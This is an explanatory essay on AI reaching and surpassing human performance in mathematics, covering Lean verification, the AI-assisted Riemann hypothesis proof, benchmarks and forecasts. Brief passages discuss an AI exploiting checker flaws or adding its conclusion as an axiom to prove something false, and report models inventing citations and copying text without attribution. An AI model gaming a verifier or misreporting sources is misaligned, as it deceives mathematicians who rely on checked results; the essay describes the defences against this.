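# When AI surpasses humans at mathematics, and what that changes in other domains

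## What would count as AI surpassing humans at mathematics?

Mathematics studies numbers, shapes and other abstract structures through proof. A proof derives a statement from agreed starting assumptions, called axioms, and a statement that has a proof is called a theorem. Until recently, people found nearly all the proofs that other people cared about. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now find them too. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproven since 1859.

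In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the point where AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking there is. Three months earlier, the number theorist Daniel Litt said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". Both can be right, because mathematics includes many tasks, and an AI system is superhuman only at those where it does better than the best human experts.

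### The parts of mathematical work

A research mathematician has to choose a question that deserves months or years of effort. Working through examples may suggest a conjecture, a precise statement that looks true but that nobody has proved. An open problem is a publicly stated question that nobody has answered. Some mathematicians spend most of their time building theories, inventing the definitions and general tools that make a family of questions approachable. Mathematicians then prove statements, check the proofs, and explain them to colleagues and students.

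In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026) gives theory-building at least as much weight as problem-solving. He divides problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, writing it up so that others can follow it, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and putting the result into textbooks in its best and most general form. Verification is needed because every mathematician with a public email address regularly receives wrong proofs of famous conjectures. Tao considers the textbook stage the slowest and the most valuable. He quotes the geometer William Thurston, who held in 1994 that the measure of success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

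For centuries nobody had to separate these stages, because a person who solved a hard problem usually also developed a new technique, taught it to students and wrote a readable account. Solved problems were therefore a fair proxy for the rest. Tao worries that this proxy fails when a machine supplies only the proof. The online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, including many that no human expert has volunteered to vouch for.

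Proving a theorem is not always the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis gives one of his own theorems as an example. The proof takes a few pages once the preliminaries are in place, and the preliminaries amount to rewriting a dozen or so older papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was realizing that this was what he needed to do.

### Formal proofs and what a checker guarantees

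Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, whereas a formal proof includes every step. Stepan Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ where each entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, if the list already contains "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the next line may be "n is even". Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it.

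AI makes this kind of checking more urgent. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Alex Kontorovich (2025) supposes that a model gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that a 1,000-step argument is entirely correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Even if a more accurate system wrote 100 papers a day with only one of them wrong, a mathematician would have to read all 100 to find it. Kontorovich would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs attached, provided he could read the formal statements himself.

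The program that does the checking is called a proof assistant, and the one most mathematicians use is Lean. Leo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Volunteers have since built Mathlib, a shared Lean library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that later proofs can cite. Formalization, which means translating ordinary mathematics into a language a proof assistant can check, used to be very laborious. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

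That theorem also makes a short example of a formal statement. It holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ when k is greater than 2. In Lean one might write:

```
import Mathlib
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ x y z k : ℕ,
  k > 2 → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

The first line loads the library. The second introduces a proposition about all x, y, z and k in ℕ, the natural numbers, and the third gives its content. Lean accepts the definition, but the proposition is false because ℕ in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x and y to be greater than 0 would fix it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard uses nearly the same example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) to distinguish a theorem's statement from its proof. Lean would reject any attempted proof of the faulty version, but if the mistake had made the statement true and easy to prove, Lean would have certified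 an easy theorem under the name of a famous one.

A checker guarantees the steps, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians mean. Buzzard asks four questions about any Lean proof: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid or does it exploit a fault in the checker? The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines. Two independent tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which number theorists had long since vetted.

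The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis took some care to get right. It comes from Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses one at a time to show why each is there. Without the clause on negative even numbers, the statement is false, since the zeta function is zero at −2. The clause on 1 is needed because of how Lean handles functions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Lean assigns one there, about −0.977. Loeffler's first version didn't exclude 1, and two colleagues pointed out the risk. If the assigned value had happened to be 0, that version would have been trivially false.

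Other statements are much harder to inspect. Buzzard reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that AI has also formalized, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them. He also looked at the 290 results with Lean code among 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily think it did.

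A fault in the checker is a smaller risk now than it was at the start of the year. Lean relies on a small trusted core, the kernel. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a spike in bugs that people found in the kernel and in rival checkers during 2026, once AI models became good at hunting for them. Breitner wrote a new checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists this checker among several independently written programs that accepted Alpöge's proof. Sutherland's record also shows that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simplest cheat, adding the desired conclusion as an axiom.

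Little doubt therefore remains about whether the hypothesis is true, but that does not mean people understand the proof. Leo Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge released no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results Lean has checked, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority because he has not convinced himself by studying them.

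### Six thresholds and their dates

Tao treats any claim about AI's mathematical ability as a template with blanks for the tools, cost, amount of human supervision, tasks, fields, success rate and standard of success. Much public disagreement comes from people filling in these blanks differently. Much of the public evidence also leaves them empty, because companies announce successes and rarely say how many attempts failed. Tao's example of better practice is First Proof, a test built from research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published. In its second round, with models from May 2026, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

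The oldest popular threshold is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. Kontorovich records that no AI system could score a point in 2023 and that several claimed gold in 2025. AI met this standard early, but it is a low one. Dozens of teenagers win gold each year, on problems that the setters already know how to solve. Litt, in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

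Litt's own threshold is much higher. He wanted AI to produce a paper as good as the best few of 2025, autonomously and, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), "at comparable cost to human experts". This was the subject of a bet, so it needed precise terms. Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (2025) specified number theory, no detailed mathematical guidance, at most $100,000 of computing per paper, the standard of the journal *Annals of Mathematics*, and Litt as judge. The terms still didn't address Litt's assumption that a system able to write one such paper could write any of them, which he later called "definitely not true". He conceded in August 2026 because he expected AI to meet the threshold very soon, though he said it had not yet done so.

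Solving a Millennium Prize Problem seems a cleaner test, but the result depends on whether the standard is a correct proof or the prize itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of them. If a correct proof is enough, AI passed this test by November 2026 at the latest. The prize also requires publication in a refereed journal or similar, a wait of at least two more years, and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), so any award for the Riemann hypothesis can come no earlier than December 2028. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not meet the institute's rules,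 because mathematicians must also understand the proof. The prize covers most of Tao's five stages, while a Lean file covers two.

How much the human contributed also matters. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. In Alpöge's case, a mathematician with an AI system surpassed every mathematician without one, which is a weaker claim than AI doing so by itself.

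In a September 2025 talk, Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University, defined a superhuman AI mathematician as one that "can prove more theorems than humans have" (Mols, 2025). If only the number of theorems matters, this test is far too easy, because a simple program can print endless true sums with their proofs. Arora described the set of all possible theorems, of which humans have proved a part. On a stricter reading, AI must prove everything in that part and also go beyond it. Proving theorems that no human had proved would meet the second requirement, but the first is hard to test fairly because the models learned from the human proofs they would have to match.

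Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, includes speed and reliability in his standard. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a system that can take any mathematical problem and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, so long as a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. AI has already come close to that speed on some problems. Friedman reports OpenAI's figure of three hours of model work, on average, for each of its October results. But that average includes only successes, while Hilton's test covers every question within human reach. People had already solved all ten of First Proof's problems, yet in May all four systems failed on the same three. Newer models would presumably do better. Most of OpenAI's papers also came without Lean code, so they would not meet the requirement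 for a formal proof. The Riemann hypothesis result doesn't show whether AI can pass Hilton's test, because it took months and humans had failed to resolve the problem for far longer than ten years.

A system could pass Hilton's test without posing a question. One reader replied to him that some mathematicians think the main bottleneck is deciding what to prove, which is much harder to verify.

The most demanding threshold compares AI working alone with humans working with AI. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, call it the "Solved Axiom": whatever a human working with AI can solve, AI can solve alone. Their model is chess, where teams of one person and one computer once played each other in "centaur" tournaments. Eventually the programs became so strong that a team tended to lose whenever its human overruled the computer's preferred move. In an extended version of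 the axiom, the AI must also be better than people at explaining its work, posing the next questions and directing its own research. Koberda and Kontorovich adopt the axiom only for the sake of argument, and in October 2026 both said that it did not describe current AI. Alpöge's guidance of Claude on the Riemann proof is consistent with that view but does not prove it, since nobody has shown that Claude would have failed without that guidance. Chess teams discovered the human's effect by losing games, but in mathematics someone would have to test AI on the same problems with and without the expert.

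| Threshold | What AI has to do | Status, early December 2026 | What the status turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | Match the best school pupils on contest problems | Met | Short problems with known solutions |
| A paper as good as the year's best | Produce it autonomously, at a cost comparable to human experts' | Disputed | Litt conceded before any paper had met his terms |
| Millennium Prize Problem: a correct proof | Prove or disprove one of the seven statements | Met | Expert guidance allowed |
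| Millennium Prize Problem: the prize | Satisfy the Clay Institute's rules | Not met | Publication, two years' wait, human understanding |
| Arora's test | Prove more theorems than humans have | Disputed | Whether "more" means a larger number or everything humans have proved and more besides |
| Hilton's test | Settle within hours anything a human could settle in ten years | Not met | Success rate across all such questions, with formal proofs |
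| "AI alone" test | Solve without help whatever a human with AI can solve | Not met | Whether expert guidance still adds anything |

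## How good is AI at mathematics now?

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By December 2026, AI systems had settled two Millennium Prize Problems and hundreds of less famous open problems. But they fail on most open problems people give them, and they often explain their proofs badly.

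### The record from July 2025 to November 2026

Some of the first open problems that AI solved came from Paul Erdős's list, which mixes famous conjectures with questions that few people had tried. The unit distance conjecture is one of the famous ones. Erdős proposed that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an AI had disproved the conjecture (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

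Two months later, on 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. Alpöge's counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions. Anyone can check a counterexample of this kind by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

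On 1 August, OpenAI released new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) singles out two of them. One is the first construction of a non-sofic group. A group is an abstract system of symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can imitate it as closely as one likes. Nobody had known whether every group is sofic. The other result is about sets of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. With enough points, three of them must form a triangle of a single colour. For two colours, six points are enough. OpenAI's AI proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential function of k, a question Gowers hadn't necessarily expected anyone to settle in his lifetime.

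In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The company used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and spent millions of dollars on computing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Its paper was 166 pages long, and OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares this with an old rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, people would have needed 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and many agents may have worked in parallel during those 17 hours, so the comparison is a better guide to the human labour saved than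 to computing costs.

OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 problems. One of them concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, but they could not rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width inside that range. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the range. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that bound is about 10²¹, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹².

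Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. Their proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how evenly the primes are spread across the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

Alpöge contributed a good deal to the mathematics. He has said that he planned to combine two different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the zeta function. Claude then got far ahead of him. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov relied on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude replaced multiplicity with an extremely long chain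 of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

Four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems remain open. They include P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) ranks P versus NP as the greatest challenge left among the problems mathematicians have cared about.

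### Tests that count the failures

Companies rarely report their failures, as Tao complained, so a list of successes doesn't show how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom list further weaknesses in the announcements up to August. Companies often left out the cost and rarely gave competing models the same problems. Mathematicians may have steered the models in ways outsiders couldn't see, and parts of a solution may have been in the literature the model was trained on.

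Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark that avoids most of these faults. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, judging them by interest and difficulty. Five AI models had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, without human guidance and on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available OpenAI model, solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none. With only two successes, Astra's true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

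A test that uses only open problems can't show whether AI fails at problems people have solved. First Proof tests this with unpublished problems that mathematicians have already solved. Its organizers ran a trial round in February 2026 without officially verifying the results. In the second round, in June, the best system got six or seven of the ten problems right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). First Proof (2026) now counts seven.

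That system, ProofCouncil, is a harness, meaning software that calls one or more models many times, divides up the work and checks the answers. In the third round, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine problems for a total of $1,888, down from $3,200 in June. OpenAI's model without a harness solved seven, up from five, and its cost fell from $117 to $36. The two additional problems ProofCouncil solved in October, compared with OpenAI's model, therefore cost more than $900 each. A gain of two is weak evidence about the rate of improvement, because there were only ten problems and they were new.

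In the third round, the organizers also gave every system 24 hours without human input and subtracted points for wrong answers, so leaving a problem blank scored better than answering it incorrectly. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some blank. Thirty expert reviewers graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, but every problem had a human solution of at most 12 pages, so the results provide little evidence of how well AI handles long arguments.

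One entry in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), a harness called Humanize, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Humanize cost about $2,000 to run, but every answer it submitted had major errors. Reviewers judged it generally weaker than OpenAI's leading model of December 2025. Claims about AI's current ability at research mathematics therefore apply only to the closed models of a few companies.

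### The October release as a sample

OpenAI disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, which let outsiders calculate a success rate for the first time. The table's percentages for full solutions, special cases, counterexamples and Lean proofs come from Leech and colleagues, and the approximate counts are calculated from those percentages.

| October release | Number | Share |
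|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | About 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9.3% of those posed |
| Fully solved | About 234 | 63% of results, 5.9% of problems posed |
| Solved in special cases only | About 100 | 27% of results, 2.5% of problems posed |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of results |
| With a complete Lean proof | | 42% |
| Papers withdrawn by 10 October | 3 of 722 | 0.4% |
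| Other proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 | |

The 9.3% figure includes partial results. The rate for full solutions is about 6%, and even that depends on proofs that nobody has checked by computer.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Errors can spread in the same way elsewhere in the release. Its 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which concerns whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new papers from the release. Neither had been independently confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The 0.4% in the table is only the share of papers that OpenAI had withdrawn after a few days, and the true error rate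 may be higher.

Results with Lean proofs are much more reliable. Aaronson noted on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one had failed. But a Lean proof establishes only the formal statement in its code. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

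Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, which removes much of the worry about hidden human guidance. The exceptions include the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI obtained in some other way. Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computing than usual.

The average of about three hours per result covers only the successes and refers to ChatGPT Pro thinking time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert it to $100 to $1,000. If OpenAI tried each problem once, and failures took as long as successes, it used about 4,000 ÷ 234 × 3 ≈ 51 hours per full solution, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000. The true figure is higher if the model worked longer on problems it couldn't solve. Even so, a few thousand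 dollars is cheap for a solution to a problem that experts had left open.

The rate can't be used to predict how the model would do on an arbitrary open problem, because the 4,000 problems weren't a random sample of open problems in mathematics. An easier list would have produced a higher rate. OpenAI had previously reported a rate of 45%, and a different choice of problems could explain much of the drop. The Erdős benchmark doesn't contradict the October rate, because it tested weaker public models on problems that Bloom had selected partly for difficulty, and it required every solution to be in Lean.

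A problem's importance to mathematicians also seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The results include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that one AI-generated ranking lists as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the success rate is 18%, about three times the overall rate for full solutions. Language models may do better on famous problems because people have written so much about them, but an AI-generated ranking might also favour the kinds of problems AI can solve.

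OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders can't examine its failures or repeat its successes. The company published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of each solution the model had effectively seen in training. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of leading mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped assemble, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying it needs such tests to develop tools for science.

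### Counterexamples and proofs

In August, Gowers argued that language models were not yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, there would already be a flood of new theorems, because models work so much faster than people. The October release looks a good deal like the start of one, although OpenAI published nothing on about nine in ten of the problems it had posed.

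Gowers also noticed that nearly all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by finding counterexamples. This is how it settled the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and the question of whether every group is sofic. He also counts the colouring result, because showing that many points are needed requires constructing a large colouring with no triangle of a single colour.

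Gowers was cautious about turning this into a theory, partly because "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, which means that there is some number N beyond which no exception occurs. Logically, N could be called a counterexample to the claim that exceptions go on forever. No mathematician would call it that, because all of Vinogradov's effort went into showing that an arbitrary large odd number is a sum of three primes, and N was a by-product. Gowers concludes that one has to ask which object the mathematician is really trying to find or reason about.

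Later results weaken Gowers's observation. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, and Leech and colleagues class most of the others as general proofs. That category includes some disproofs of universal statements, so Gowers might count more than 78. Recent results on famous problems don't fit the pattern either. The October result on the zeta function and the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis both show something about every zero in an infinite set, and neither does so by presenting an unusual object.

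Models could still be better at finding counterexamples than at proving theorems. That depends on how many of the 4,000 problems a counterexample could have settled, which nobody knows. Models solved 78 problems of this kind and 294 of the others. If 21% of the 4,000 were of this kind, the two success rates would be equal. If only 10% were, the rates would be 19.5% for these problems and 8.2% for the rest. The October release therefore shows that AI can do far more than find counterexamples, but it leaves open whether counterexamples are easier for it.

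### A proof that no one can yet read

People claim proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Experts would normally spend months reading a serious attempt, but nobody could read this one that way because Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and no paper.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes how he checked the proof. Using Claude Code to run the process on his university's servers, he made much the same checks as Sutherland. A separately written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend.

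On the day of the release, Aaronson bet that the proof would stand but said he was not completely sure. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign of that here. Later checks largely address this concern. Breitner's checker and a second one, con-ron, both accepted the proof, and both checkers have themselves been proved correct, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere.

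Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without understanding why it is true. As Yates points out, they had already proved hundreds of results that assume it, and all of these now hold unconditionally. They still lack an explanation they could teach or adapt to other problems, and Aaronson expects finding one to take years.

Rubinstein's attempt at an explanation, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, was 265 pages long by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from known theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, without proving any of them outright. A reader can therefore follow the top level of the argument but has to trust Lean for the rest.

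On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also made a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that the shorter version proves the same five theorems, and six checkers accepted it. Since the proof shrank this much in five days, much of its original length probably came from how Alpöge and Claude produced it. A readable version may therefore arrive sooner than Aaronson expects, although even 76,000 lines of Lean is still far from an explanation.

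A human may also have found a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026) released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement*. Vakil said Masullo had used no AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining the work for months, and Vakil said it looked good so far. They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before announcing it, but Vakil instead asked readers to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

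Masullo's draft had no formal verification when Vakil released it, so it was much weaker evidence than a proof that several programs had verified. If the draft is correct, the hypothesis would no longer be an example of something only AI could prove, and the main difference between AI and people in this case would be that Alpöge and Claude took months. Mathematicians would also have a proof that a person wrote for other people to read.

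### Where people still lead

Writing is the clearest human advantage in the test results. In First Proof's third round, a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. Reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Citation had improved since June, when the models invented references and sometimes copied passages from papers word for word without naming the source, as Wang Fang (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*. ProofCouncil uses Astra as one of its base models but cites better, so some of the weakness comes from how people use the models.

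People may also do better when a problem needs an idea that is far from anything in print. After the June round, Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team looked at the problems every system had failed. On some, the AI never found a clever idea central to the human solution. On others, it took the right approach but could not complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organizers, thought the subjects and proof methods of these problems were further from the published literature. She doubted that the problems were harder than the rest.

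The October proof about the zeta function partly fits her suggestion. Leech and colleagues note that it introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after the multiples of various primes are removed. But the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians also often advance by combining known methods, and none had managed this combination. The Riemann proof is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI only recombines what it has read, because Alpöge credits Claude with steps that astonished him.

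A human, Alpöge, chose the approach for the Riemann proof, but most of the October results needed only a prompt. This may be because harder problems need more expert guidance, or because companies assign mathematicians to the problems they care about most. Humans also still do most of the theory-building and mostly decide which problems are worth solving, and neither the October release nor First Proof tested AI on either task.

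## What did forecasters predict, and how did they score?

Most forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to solve famous mathematical problems. In late 2024, AI researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve one in about 2054, but it did so in 2026. But one group predicted AI's score on a hard mathematics benchmark a year ahead to within a percentage point, and several well-known predictions by technology executives were too early.

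### How to score a probability

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a single outcome rarely proves them right or wrong. The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. It is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 10% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

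Forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and any other forecast has a worse expected score.

A good forecaster can score badly on a single event. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10% still happen about one time in ten. Judging calibration therefore takes many events that are reasonably independent of one another.

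### Olympiad gold

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

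Forecasters were asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-level performance in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Both groups also underestimated language models on three other tests. Superforecasters gave 9.3% to the result the models achieved on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

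The superforecasters' four misses are closer to one surprise than to four, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Suppose a forecaster gave very fast progress a 10% chance and expected all four outcomes in that case and none otherwise. That forecaster would have given 10% to each outcome and also 10% to all four together. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the misses would have been much stronger evidence of poor forecasting.

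Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters misjudged AI, but they weren't generally pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

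In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, bet on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. They disagreed about whether AI progress would be gradual or come in sudden jumps. Christiano put the chance of gold at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Yudkowsky won, but if he meant only slightly more than 16%, his forecast scores about 0.71, where lower is better. Christiano's scores at least 0.85. If we take the forecasts as 16% and 8%, the outcome was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. That is far from enough to settle their argument about AI progress.

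### Solving a Millennium Prize Problem

The 2054 date comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the 2024 edition of a survey that AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who compared many forecasts with their outcomes in October 2026, cites it as evidence that almost nobody foresaw AI's progress in mathematics (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

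In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts based such dates on respondents' estimates of when particular tasks would become feasible for AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. Each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included solving a Millennium Prize Problem and installing the wiring in a house.

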